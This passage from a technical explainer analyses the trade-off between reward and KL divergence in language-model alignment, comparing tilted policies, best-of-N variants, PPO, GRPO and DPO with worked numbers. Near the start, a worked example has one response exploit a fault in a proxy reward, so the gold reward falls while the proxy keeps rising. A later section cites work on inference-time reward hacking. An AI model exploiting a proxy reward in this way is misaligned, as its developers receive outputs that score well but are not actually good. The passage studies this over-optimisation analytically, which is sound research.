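
The ratio π_λ/π0 equals exp(r/λ)/Z and is the factor by which the tilt multiplies a response's probability. In the example at λ = 0.25, the ratios are 0.42, 0.77 and 10.6. Averaging r′ times this ratio over the reference policy gives the average of r′ under the tilted policy. The ratio averages to one, so subtracting the reference average of r′ leaves the covariance of r′ and the ratio. Everything on the right-hand side is an average under the reference policy, so a developer can estimate the frontier before training.

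When r′ is r, the covariance is the gain on the frontier. But r′ can also be a different score, such as the gold reward when r is a proxy. Suppose the third response in the example exploits a fault in the proxy, and its gold reward is 0 instead of 0.820. The average gold reward is 0.0448 under the reference policy. It rises slightly to 0.0457 at λ = 1, then falls to 0.0302 at λ = 0.25 and 0.001 at λ = 0.1, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using such calculations to choose between reward models. The calculations require gold scores for a sample of the reference policy's responses, but no fine-tuning.

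### Estimating the frontier

For one prompt and one value of λ, the estimate takes five steps:

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy.
2. Score each with the reward r, and with r′ if it differs.
3. Give response i the weight w_i = exp(r_i/λ) / Σ_j exp(r_j/λ), so that the weights add up to one.
4. Estimate the gain as the weighted average of r′ minus its plain average.
5. Estimate the divergence as Σ_i w_i·log(n·w_i), which equals the weighted average of r divided by λ, minus the logarithm of the average of exp(r_j/λ).

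The same responses and scores serve for every λ, so repeating steps 3 to 5 traces the whole curve at little extra cost. Averaging the gains and divergences over prompts gives the frontier for a set of prompts. (The definition of the estimator printed in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* multiplies r by exp(r′/λ) where it should multiply r′ by exp(r/λ). The theorem and the convergence proof have the right version, and the slip has no effect when r′ = r.)

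*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same reweighting to study how the gold reward improves with the number of human comparisons used to train a reward model. With best-of-N, the gain in gold reward grew as the square root of the logarithm of that number. The reweighted policy gave the same pattern, without any reinforcement learning runs.

A small sample can give a badly wrong estimate of the gain. Suppose we draw 20 responses in the three-response example and set λ = 0.25. If we draw the worst response 15 times, the middle one 4 times and the best one once, the estimate is 0.378, which is correct. If we draw the worst 14 times, the middle one 4 times and the best twice, the estimate is 0.469. The sample misses the best response 36% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.016 if the worst appears 16 times and the middle one 4 times. The error shrinks in proportion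 to 1/√n, where n is the number of responses drawn. By the variance formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the standard error at this λ is about 0.70/√n, or 0.022 with 1,000 responses.

They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model (Zephyr) answering prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and on a 1-billion-parameter model (Pythia) summarising Reddit posts. The estimated gain typically stabilised with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt. For the final curves, they drew 10,000 responses per prompt and varied λ from 0.01 to 10. Curves from 1,000 and 10,000 responses nearly coincided over most of the range, but those from 10 or 100 gave rewards that were too low and ended too early. The models they trained with reinforcement learning and DPO were well below the curve.

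### Why small penalties are hard

As λ falls, the tilted policy puts more of its probability on responses that the reference rarely gives, so a sample from the reference contains few or none of them. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, in fairly general settings, an accurate estimate by reweighting needs about exp(K) samples, where K is the divergence of the target from the distribution sampled. That is about 150 responses at 5 nats and about 22,000 at 10 nats.

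These figures are only orders of magnitude. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the bounds behind them. Applied to the estimate of Z, they imply that with exp(K + t) samples the average relative error is at most

exp(−t/4) + 2·√P( log(π_λ/π0) > K + t/2 ),

where P is the probability under the tilted policy. With t = 8, which means about 3,000 times as many samples, the first term is still 0.14. The second term is small only if the log-ratio rarely rises far above its average. For a normal reward, the log-ratio has a standard deviation of √(2K), or 4 nats when K is 8, so the threshold is not sharp. Below the threshold there is a matching bound on the chance that the estimate of Z comes close to the true value. Too small a sample usually gives too low an answer, because it misses the rare responses that contribute most to Z.

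The divergence estimate in step 5 equals log n minus the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. The entropy is log n when all the weights are equal and zero when one response has all the weight. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* that, on average, the estimate exceeds the true divergence by less than log 2, or 0.69 nats, whatever the sample size and however extreme the weights. Their numerical search suggests that the largest possible average excess is closer to 0.15 nats.

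No similar guarantee rules out estimates that are too low. Entropy cannot be negative, so the estimate cannot exceed log n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 responses and 9.2 for 10,000. If the tilted policy is 20 nats from the reference, an estimate from 10,000 responses is too low by at least 10.8 nats.

Because of this cap, the far ends of the Apple curves mostly describe the best responses in the sample. The curve for harmful prompts ends at 9.14 nats, only 0.07 below the highest value that 10,000 responses can produce. That gap is the average entropy of the weights, so for a typical prompt nearly all the weight is on a single response. The summarisation curve ends at 7.96 nats, where the entropy is 1.25 nats, equivalent to three or four equally weighted responses. The true frontier is probably higher at these far ends, since smaller samples also gave rewards that were too low, and it may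 keep rising at larger budgets. The estimates are much better supported at a few nats, where many responses share the weight. Monteiro Paes and colleagues list slow convergence at small λ as a limitation.

### Sharing a budget between prompts

The same penalty produces different divergences on different prompts. Phan and colleagues show how large the effect can be, using a reference policy over eight outcomes. They fixed this policy, the range of rewards and λ, and changed only which outcomes had the high rewards. The tilted policy stayed close to the reference when the high rewards went to likely outcomes, and moved much further when they went to rare ones.

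When a developer limits only the average divergence over prompts, the best way to share it is to use one λ for all of them. Suppose the frontier's slope is 0.3 on one prompt and 0.1 on another equally common one. Moving 0.01 nats from the second to the first gains about 0.003 of reward and loses about 0.001. Such transfers keep helping until the slopes are equal, and the slope on each prompt is λ. (A prompt that has already reached the flat part of its frontier has nothing more to gain and receives no more.)

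For a weak tilt, the expansion behind Lam's formula gives each prompt's share. A prompt on which the reward has variance V receives about V/(2λ²) nats and gains about V/λ. Prompts with more variation in reward therefore receive more divergence, and a prompt on which every response scores the same receives none. If the rewards are normal, these formulas hold at any λ. Take two equally common prompts on which the reward has standard deviations of 1 and 3:

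| How the budget is shared | KL, prompt 1 | KL, prompt 2 | Average KL | Gain, prompt 1 | Gain, prompt 2 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One λ (λ = 1) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Equal budgets | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.24 | 6.71 | 4.47 |

Sharing one λ gives 12% more reward for the same average divergence. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the reward varies more on the second prompt. Its responses may differ more in quality, or the reward model may be noisier on that kind of prompt. In either case, the optimum gives the second prompt nine times the divergence of the first.

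The choice also affects how a method scores against the frontier. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use a single λ and average over prompts, so their curve includes the benefit of shifting divergence to the prompts where it raises reward most. In the example, a method that achieved the best possible reward on each prompt at exactly 2.5 nats would still have an average reward gain about a tenth below that curve.

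## How close does best-of-N come to the frontier?

Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N responses. Because only their ranking matters, it uses about the same divergence on every prompt. This makes its divergence easy to calculate, and also explains why best-of-N earns less reward than the frontier allows.

### The divergence of best-of-N

Suppose that no two responses to a prompt have the same reward and that each one is very unlikely. Give every response a percentile u between 0 and 1, the probability that a draw from the reference policy scores no higher. A response from the reference is equally likely to have any percentile. The best of N draws has a percentile below u only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N. Its density is therefore N·u^(N−1), compared with 1 under the reference, so best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u by N·u^(N−1). The divergence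 is the average logarithm of this factor:

KL = log N + (N−1)·E[log u] = log N − (N−1)/N.

The last step holds because log u averages −1/N over the responses that best-of-N returns. The divergence is 0.64 nats with N = 4 and 3.62 nats with N = 100. For large N, it is about one nat below log N. Treating the N responses as a random codebook gives log N as the limit. The formula does not depend on the prompt or the scale of the reward.

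*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers have treated it as exact. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the worse one only if all N draws are the worse one, which has probability 1/2^N. The divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats, while the formula gives 3.62 nats at N = 100 and keeps rising as N grows.

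The formula can overestimate the divergence but never underestimate it. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per response, in order of reward, with widths equal to the reference probabilities, then drawing a response is the same as drawing a random number from that range and reporting which interval it falls in. The formula gives the divergence for the number itself. Reporting only the interval discards information, and by the data processing inequality this cannot increase the KL divergence.

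Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the same bound in a different way that also covers tied rewards and infinite sets of responses. Any reward distribution can be produced by applying a non-decreasing function to an exponential random variable. Because the function preserves order, the highest of N rewards is the same function applied to the highest of N exponential variables. The divergence between that maximum and a single exponential variable is exactly log N − (N−1)/N, and applying the function cannot increase it, by the data processing inequality. The formula is exact if the function never gives two inputs the same reward and each reward belongs to a single response. Mroueh also bounds the divergence in the opposite order, KL(π0‖π), by N − 1 − log N. This bound is 94 nats at N = 100, and it is large because best-of-N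 almost never returns some responses that the reference often gives.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula's error is at most 2N(N−1) times the probability that two draws from the reference are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the error at N = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. The formula fails when the reference is likely to give the best response several times among the N draws. In tests with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula's value was already well above their tighter estimates at about N = 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?".

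For such cases, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only N and the reference probability of the returned response. In the two-response example at N = 4, the estimator gives 0.50 nats and the formula gives 0.64, while the true divergence is 0.46. They conjecture that the estimator is never below the true divergence on average, and tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this. The formula never gives less than the true divergence, so published curves that use it can make best-of-N look worse than it is, but not better.

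### Nearly optimal for win rate

The win rate of a policy is the probability that its response scores higher than one drawn from the reference policy, with ties counting as half. For best-of-N, it is N/(N+1) when ties are negligible. The comparison involves N + 1 independent draws from the reference policy, N for best-of-N and one for the reference, and each is equally likely to score highest. Best-of-N loses only when the reference's draw scores highest, which has probability 1/(N+1). Beirami and colleagues prove that ties can only lower the win rate.

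A policy's win rate is its average percentile. The highest win rate at a given divergence is therefore the frontier for a reward equal to the percentile u, and the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to exp(u/λ). At the divergence of best-of-2, the highest possible win rate is 67.6%, and best-of-2 achieves 66.7%. At N = 4 the figures are 80.4% and 80.0%, and at N = 16 they differ by about 0.01 percentage points. Beirami and colleagues cite Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, who similarly found that the gap is small when every response has a tiny probability.

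Not all methods that select from samples come as close to the frontier as best-of-N. Beirami and colleagues also analyse "rewind-and-repeat", which draws responses until one reaches a fixed reward. If a draw reaches that reward with probability w, the divergence is log(1/w) and the win rate is 1 − w/2. To match the 99.0% win rate of best-of-100, this method needs 3.92 nats instead of 3.62, but on average only about 50 draws instead of 100.

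The factor N·u^(N−1) explains why best-of-N does so well on win rate. It equals N·exp((N−1)·log u), which is exactly the tilt for a reward of log u with λ = 1/(N−1), so best-of-N is optimal for that reward. When N is large, nearly all the returned responses have percentiles close to 1, where log u is almost equal to u − 1. This is the win-rate reward u minus a constant, so best-of-N is also almost optimal for win rate.

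Best-of-N cannot be optimal for every reward, because it uses only ranks. Replacing r with r³ or exp(r) does not change which response wins, but it does change the frontier and the tilted policies. Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, if ties are impossible, best-of-N equals a tilted policy exactly when the reward has a maximum b and its distance below b is exponentially distributed with mean (N−1)λ. Such a reward is log u, up to scale and an added constant. With only two possible responses, best-of-N is on the frontier because every policy that raises the better response's probability is a tilted policy.

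### A normally distributed reward

If the rewards of the reference policy's responses instead have a standard normal distribution, the frontier is √(2·KL), and the expected reward of best-of-N is the expected maximum of N draws from that distribution.

| N | KL from π0 | Expected reward | Frontier at the same KL | Ratio | KL to the tilted policy with equal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.636 | 1.029 | 1.128 | 0.912 | 0.106 |
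| 16 | 1.835 | 1.766 | 1.916 | 0.922 | 0.276 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 2.508 | 2.689 | 0.933 | 0.471 |
| 10,000 | 8.210 | 3.852 | 4.052 | 0.950 | 0.793 |

Best-of-N gets closer to the frontier in expected reward as N grows, but it also gets further from the tilted policy with the same reward, as measured in the last column.

The identity ε = λ·KL(π‖π_λ) shows how both can happen. When best-of-N and the tilted policy have the same expected reward, their penalised objectives differ only in the penalty, so the KL between them is the extra divergence that best-of-N uses. At N = 100, best-of-N reaches a reward of 2.508 with 3.615 nats and the tilted policy reaches it with 3.144, a difference of 0.471. The extra divergence grows with N, but more slowly than the total, so its share of the total falls from 17% at N = 4 to 10% at N = 10,000. The ratio in the table is the square root of one minus this share.

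The waste grows because best-of-N narrows the distribution of rewards, while tilting only shifts it. The tilted policy's rewards therefore always have a standard deviation of 1, whereas the standard deviation of the maximum of N draws falls from 0.70 at N = 4 to 0.43 at N = 100 and 0.31 at N = 10,000. Normal distributions with these three standard deviations would have KL divergences of 0.10, 0.44 and 0.73 nats from a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1. These divergences account for most of the last column.

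The policies differ at both ends of the reward range. About 6.6% of the tilted policy's responses have a reward below 1, compared with about 3 in 100 million for best-of-100, because all 100 draws would have to fall below 1. Best-of-N cannot multiply any response's probability by more than N, whereas the tilted policy multiplies the probability of a response with a reward of 4 by about 980. As a result, 6.8% of the tilted policy's responses have a reward above 4, compared with 0.3% for best-of-100. Best-of-N uses divergence to avoid mediocre responses, but using it to favour exceptional ones would gain more reward.

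Across several prompts, best-of-N also loses reward because it uses the same divergence on each. On the earlier pair of prompts, whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 3, best-of-100 gains 5.02 on average, while the frontier with a single λ allows 6.01 at the same average divergence. The ratio of best-of-100's gain to the frontier's is therefore 0.83, down from 0.93 on a single prompt.

### A rare response that is far better

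The loss can be much larger when the reward is skewed. In the three-response example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, the best response scores far above the other two but has a 5% probability. The table compares best-of-4 and a softer version of it, each with a tilted policy at the same divergence.

| Policy | Worst | Middle | Best | Expected reward | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
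| Reference | 0.750 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.316 | 0.498 | 0.185 | 0.239 | 0.425 |
| Tilted, λ = 0.336 | 0.466 | 0.193 | 0.340 | 0.318 | 0.425 |
| Soft best-of-4, λ = 0.25 | 0.594 | 0.243 | 0.164 | 0.184 | 0.102 |
| Tilted, λ = 0.564 | 0.616 | 0.213 | 0.171 | 0.185 | 0.102 |

Best-of-4 gains 0.153 over the reference, which is 66% of the 0.232 that the frontier allows. The middle response is only slightly better than the worst, but best-of-4 selects it whenever it is sampled and the best response is not. This makes the middle response 2.5 times as likely under best-of-4, while the tilted policy makes it slightly less likely. The tilted policy instead uses its divergence to make the best response 6.8 times as likely, whereas best-of-4 can make a response at most four times as likely.

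For best-of-4, the formula gives a divergence of 0.636 nats, but the true value is 0.425. Compared with the best possible gain at 0.636 nats, best-of-4 would appear to achieve only 51%. With N = 50, best-of-N usually draws the best response at least once and achieves about 99% of the possible gain.

### What the asymptotic results mean

Yang and colleagues assume independent tokens and an additive reward, and show that best-of-N and the tilted policy become equivalent for long responses. They fix the budget at δ nats per token and let the number of tokens, m, grow, so the total budget is Δ = mδ, with N = exp(Δ). As m grows, the token frequencies in the response that best-of-N returns approach those of the tilted policy, and the two methods' rewards per token become equal.

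The introduction to their paper describes the divergence between the two policies as vanishingly small. However, the theorem states only that

KL(best-of-N‖π_λ) / m → 0.

The policies are thus close in divergence per token, but the total divergence may still grow. The proof shows that the gap in reward per token disappears, but a tiny gap per token can add up over a long response. Balasundaram and Rameshwar later extended the theorem to Markov models, again for KL per token.

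A rough calculation suggests that, with independent tokens, the total gap between best-of-N and the tilted policy grows with the response length m. The tilted policy draws its tokens independently, so its total reward has a standard deviation proportional to √m, whereas the spread of the maximum of exp(mδ) draws does not grow with m. This mismatch contributes about ½·log m nats, so making the response 100 times as long adds about 2.3 nats. The gap per token soon becomes negligible as m grows. The total gap also grows slowly when the reward is normal. Best-of-N is then 0.31 nats away from a tilted policy with a budget of the full log N at N = 4, and 0.89 nats away at N = 10,000.

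A small example by Yang and colleagues shows how best-of-N differs from the tilted policy. A model generates two tokens, and the token with the highest reward has a 20% probability each time. Best-of-2 returns that token in each position 33% of the time. If the positions were independent, as they are under the tilted policy, it would appear in both 11% of the time. The actual figure is 7.8%, because the pair has a probability of 4% under the reference model and best-of-2 can at most double it.

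The required number of samples also limits how far the theorem applies in practice. For a 200-token response, reaching a divergence of 0.5 nats per token would take about 10^43 samples.

Yang and colleagues also ran numerical tests without the two assumptions, using random distributions for the reference and the reward. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, the total divergence between best-of-N and the tilted policy was at most 0.01 nats for every N up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats. The 0.01 nats is far below the 0.47 nats for a normal reward at N = 100, but the two rewards have different distributions. The reward in the tests was the logarithm of a random probability. If those probabilities came from rescaled uniform random numbers, the reward would be almost exactly log u, the exceptional reward for which best-of-N is a tilted policy.

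Mroueh gives a bound on the total divergence at finite N. If all rewards lie between −B and B, N = exp(Δ), and the tilted policy has divergence Δ from the reference, then

KL(best-of-N‖π_λ) ≤ 2.51·(B/λ)·(exp(2B/λ) − 1)·exp(−Δ/2).

The last factor shrinks as N grows, but the constant in front grows faster. Tilting changes each response's probability by at most a factor of exp(2B/λ), so Δ is at most 2B/λ, and exp(2B/λ) is at least N. The bound is therefore at least 2.6 nats at N = 4, 57 at N = 100 and about 1,150 at N = 10,000. In the three-response example at N = 4, the bound is 107 nats, while the true divergence is 0.60 nats. The bound is correct but too loose to show how close the two policies are.

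### Softer ways to select

Soft best-of-N, which picks one of N responses with probability proportional to exp(r/λ), addresses the main weakness of best-of-N by using the size of the rewards as well as their order. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that

KL(π_λ‖soft best-of-N) ≤ log(1 + V/N),

where V is the variance of the ratio π_λ/π0 under the reference. In the three-response example at λ = 0.25, V is 4.84, so the bound is 0.79 nats at N = 4, 0.09 at N = 50 and 0.005 at N = 1,000. The paper also shows that, in general, the error cannot shrink faster than 1/N.

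Soft best-of-N can be close to the frontier while still far from its target. In the table above, soft best-of-4 with λ = 0.25 achieves 99% of the gain possible at its divergence. But that divergence is only 0.102 nats, compared with 0.933 for its target, the tilted policy with λ = 0.25. Its output is much closer to the tilted policy with λ = 0.564 than to the target. Setting λ to 0.25 and drawing only four responses therefore produces a much smaller change than the target policy would.

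With enough samples, soft best-of-N can approximate any tilted policy and so reach any point on the frontier. With a fixed N, lowering λ eventually turns it into ordinary best-of-N. The number of samples needed rises quickly as the tilt gets stronger. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper guarantees an error of at most 0.1 nats with 100 samples only if λ is at least 0.27. Halving λ raises the number of samples needed for the same guarantee to 4,200.

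Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose best-of-Poisson, which randomises N instead. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many responses. The probability of a response at percentile u is then multiplied by

(μu + 1)·exp(μ(u − 1)).

Apart from the slowly changing term μu + 1, this is the tilt for a reward of u. Khalaf and colleagues found numerically that when the reward is uniformly distributed, best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more divergence than the tilted policy to reach the same expected reward. Under the same reward distribution, ordinary best-of-N needs at most 0.023 nats more than the tilted policy, at N = 3, and 0.002 more at N = 16. Best-of-Poisson therefore helps mainly at small N. It can also reach divergences between those of whole-number N,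 because μ can take any positive value.

Khalaf and colleagues argue that assuming a uniform reward loses little generality, since a developer can convert any score to a percentile. The conversion leaves best-of-N and best-of-Poisson unchanged, but it replaces the original reward with the win rate, so the near-optimality result does not apply if the size of the original reward matters. Best-of-Poisson cannot increase a response's probability by more than a factor of μ + 1, so it gives too little weight to rare, exceptional responses.

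### Selecting whole responses or single steps

All these methods need many samples when they select among long, complete responses. Good and bad steps tend to cancel out in a long response, so most rewards are close to the average and a much better response is very rare. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* compares selecting complete responses with selecting at each step, assuming independent steps and an additive reward. Both have the same frontier, but selecting complete responses takes far more samples to approach it.

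Suppose a response has 200 steps, each good with probability 0.5, and the reward is the fraction of good steps. If we draw two candidates for each step and keep the better one, 75% of the steps are good. This takes 400 single-step draws. The divergence is 0.131 nats per step, or 26 nats in total, and in this example the result is exactly on the frontier. The probability that a complete response from the reference has at least 75% good steps is below exp(−26), so finding one would take more than 200 billion complete responses on average. The number of samples that soft best-of-N needs for its guarantee also grows exponentially with length.

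Stepwise selection requires running the reward model on unfinished text at every step, which takes a lot of compute. The scores must also predict how good the finished response will be, but a promising first step may lead to a proof that fails.

Blockwise best-of-N is a compromise that chooses among N continuations of several tokens at a time. Beirami and colleagues report that it generally needs an N about ten times smaller than ordinary best-of-N to reach a similar trade-off between reward and divergence. Divergences add up over blocks, so ten blocks with N = 4 can reach a divergence of up to 6.4 nats while generating only as many tokens as four complete responses. Ordinary best-of-N would need about 1,600 responses to reach that divergence. The reward gained from it depends on how well the scores for partial responses predict the final reward.

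## Why do RLHF and DPO fall short of the frontier?

Best-of-N comes close to the frontier, but it has to generate N responses for every answer. RLHF and DPO train the model once, after which it needs only one sample per answer. Both are also designed to produce the tilted policy, which lies exactly on the frontier, so in theory they should beat best-of-N. But when Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured them, the best trained model reached 77% of the highest gain on the estimated frontier, while best-of-N reached 98%.

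### Three methods with the same ideal solution

PPO maximises the penalised objective directly. The tilted policy π_λ achieves the maximum, and any other policy π falls short of it by λ·KL(π‖π_λ), so raising the objective is the same as reducing this divergence.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a variant of PPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO instead draws a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) sets it out, response i has the advantage

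A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

and training maximises the average over the group of

min( ρ_i·A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A_i ) − β·KL(π‖π0).

Here ρ_i is the response's current probability divided by its probability when the group was drawn, and "clip" keeps this ratio between 1 − c and 1 + c. Responses with positive advantages become more likely and the others less likely. If all the responses in a group score the same, even because they are all wrong, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't change the model.

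For a single prompt, GRPO's ideal solution is also a tilted policy. But GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation σ, which has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by σ, so λ is βσ and differs between prompts. If the rewards are normally distributed, the divergence σ²/(2λ²) becomes 1/(2β²) on every prompt, so the ideal solution gives every prompt the same budget. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, equal budgets gained about a tenth less reward than a single λ.

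DPO reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the tilted policy's formula, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = λ log( π_λ(y|x)/π0(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person prefers response y_w to y_l with probability s(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where s(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Inserting the formula for both rewards cancels λ log Z(x), which is the same for each, and leaves

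s( λ log( π_λ(y_w|x)/π0(y_w|x) ) − λ log( π_λ(y_l|x)/π0(y_l|x) ) ).

The tilted policy is unknown, but people's choices are not. DPO therefore puts the policy being trained, π, in place of π_λ and adjusts it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. The loss is the average over the recorded pairs of

−log s( λ log( π(y_w|x)/π0(y_w|x) ) − λ log( π(y_l|x)/π0(y_l|x) ) ).

The quantity λ log(π/π0) acts as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The step's weight is close to one when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly and close to zero when it ranks the pair correctly. The loss has its minimum at the tilted policy if there are unlimited comparisons covering every response, choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the network can represent any distribution.

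### What holds back PPO and GRPO

The theory describes the policy at the end of training, but not the policies along the way. Suppose a policy has one adjustable score per response, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. If training follows the exact gradient of the objective, each score initially changes at a rate of π(y)·(r(y) − E[r]). Tilting instead changes the scores in proportion to r(y) − E[r]. The extra factor π(y) makes the scores of rare responses change more slowly, even when those responses have high reward.

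In the three-response example, where the best response has a probability of 5%, tilting increases the log-odds of the best response over the worst 5.4 times as fast as the log-odds of the middle response over the worst. Under gradient ascent, this ratio starts at 1.3. For small moves, the fraction of the frontier's gain that a policy achieves at the same divergence equals the correlation, under the reference, between the reward and the changes in log-probability. Here that correlation is 0.77. With enough training the policy would still converge on the tilted policy, but if training stops early, the policy lies below the frontier even without noise. Real networks and optimisers take other routes, so 0.77 is not a prediction for them. Stopping early is still relevant to published curves for PPO, GRPO and DPO, because they usually plot checkpoints, which are policies saved partway through training.

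Noise adds to the problem, because training estimates the gradient from a limited number of responses. In the basic version of the method, each sampled response changes the weights in the direction that makes it more likely, multiplied by

r − λ log(π/π0) − b,

where b is a baseline that does not depend on the response. The baseline does not affect the average update, but it affects the noise. At the optimum, r − λ log(π_λ/π0) equals λ log Z for every response, so a baseline of λ log Z would remove the noise there completely. Rafailov and colleagues point out that without this term the updates can have high variance, and that a critic that learns to estimate it can be hard to train. GRPO's advantages leave out the penalty, so even at the optimum the push from the reward and the pull from the penalty cancel only on average. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a test on a simple bandit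 problem, which involves single choices and no long texts. GRPO and basic policy gradient levelled off at a higher error than the two other methods tested.

Training also can't reinforce a response that it hasn't sampled. In the three-response example, a group of 16 samples misses the best response 44% of the time. A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in about one in 625 groups of that size, whereas best-of-10,000 draws it 63% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable, because training uses many prompts, and learning from one can carry over to others. Still, Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that training's smaller number of samples per prompt may be one reason for the gap.

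Clipping slows the process further. With c = 0.2, a good response stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20% since the batch was drawn. In the earlier example with a normally distributed reward, the tilted policy made a response with a reward of 4 about 980 times as likely. An increase that large would take at least 38 batches containing that response if nothing else raised its probability. Clipping keeps training stable, but it does not enforce a KL budget because it limits the change from the previous policy, not from π0.

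### What DPO's pairs leave undetermined

DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it has no sampling noise of this kind. But its loss depends on the policy only through the probabilities the policy assigns to the responses in those pairs. The loss includes the penalty λ but no term that measures KL(π‖π0).

Suppose the reference gives responses A and B a probability of almost 0.5 each and a third response, C, a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. The data contain one comparison, in which A beat B. With λ = 0.1, the following two policies have exactly the same loss:

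| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from π0 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves probability from B to A | 0.999 | 0.001 | almost 0 | 0.406 | 0.69 |
| Moves probability to C | 0.000999 | 0.000001 | 0.999 | 0.406 | 23.0 |

The losses are equal because A is 999 times as likely as B in both. Nobody has judged C, but the loss allows the policy to produce it almost every time.

The loss also has no minimum in this example. Since A won its only comparison, making B less likely always lowers the loss, whatever the value of λ. If A had won 73% of many comparisons with B, the fitted difference in implicit reward would stop at 1, but in practice most pairs appear in the data only once.

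*Beyond RLHF* (2025) cites a proof by Fisch and colleagues that DPO can converge to a degenerate distribution, and work by Song and colleagues showing that DPO's guarantees require the reference policy to cover all the relevant responses. RLHF samples from the current policy and penalizes divergence on those samples, so it would immediately penalize a move towards C.

As a remedy, *Beyond RLHF* adds an explicit KL penalty to a loss like DPO's. It also derives a better guarantee for a method resembling RLHF than for one resembling DPO. It assumes that people's preferences follow directly from an ideal language model's response probabilities, instead of starting from a reward with a penalty.

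In practice, DPO's divergence stays small mostly because training starts at π0 and takes a limited number of small steps. The learning rate sets the size of those steps, so it can matter as much as λ.

### When the network cannot represent the target

If a network cannot reproduce the tilted policy π_λ, the policy π that it learns depends on which direction of KL divergence training minimises. RLHF minimises KL(π‖π_λ). *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (Ji, Lu et al., 2024) proves that a generalised version of DPO that compares many responses using their reward scores minimises the reverse, KL(π_λ‖π), as the number of responses grows.

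Suppose a response has two halves, each written in style A or style B, and the reward is 1 if the styles match and 0 if they clash. The reference gives the four combinations equal probabilities, and λ is 0.455 as before. Now suppose the network has to choose the style of each half independently. The best fits are:

| Policy | AA | BB | Mixed styles | Expected reward | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
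| Reference | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Tilted (out of reach) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.368 |
| Minimises KL(π‖π_λ) | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.262 |
| Minimises KL(π_λ‖π) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |

Minimising KL(π‖π_λ) produces a policy that favours one style, either A or B equally well, and gives up most of the other. This policy is below the frontier, which allows a reward of 0.845 at 0.262 nats. Minimising KL(π_λ‖π) requires the policy to cover both AA and BB. Because the halves are independent, covering both produces mixed styles half the time, so the policy stays at the reference. It is on the frontier only because no other policy has zero divergence, and it gains no reward.

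Real language models can match the second half of a response to the first, so their limits are subtler. Ji and colleagues cite a proof by Lin and colleagues that models generating one token at a time cannot represent every distribution of the tilted form. It is unclear how much reward a large model loses on ordinary prompts because of this.

To test the effect of the KL direction, Ji and colleagues built a method called EXO. It draws K responses from the reference and fits the policy's relative weights on them to the tilted weights, minimising KL in the same direction as RLHF. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively, and measured true reward and whole-response divergence on 512 test prompts. EXO earned more reward than DPO at the same divergence, both with preference pairs and with reward scores. The generalised DPO improved when K rose to 4 but got worse at 8, while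 EXO's curve stabilised, as one would expect if DPO were fitting the less suitable direction increasingly accurately.

### Apple's comparison with the frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues had estimated the frontier from the reference policy's own responses, so they could show how far each method was from the best possible result. Most comparisons show only which method is ahead. They used the same two tasks as for the estimate. Zephyr-7B answered harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, and Pythia-1B summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The reward model for Zephyr came from human comparisons of how safe responses were, and the one for Pythia came from human comparisons of summaries.

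They varied N from 1 to 10,000 for best-of-N and listed 92 training runs of the other methods with different penalties, learning rates and other settings. In their plots, best-of-N lay on or near the frontier throughout, and PPO, GRPO and DPO lay substantially below it at every divergence tested. The appendix gives the highest gain of each run within the range of the estimated frontier, which ends at 9.14 nats for BeaverTails and 7.96 for TL;DR:

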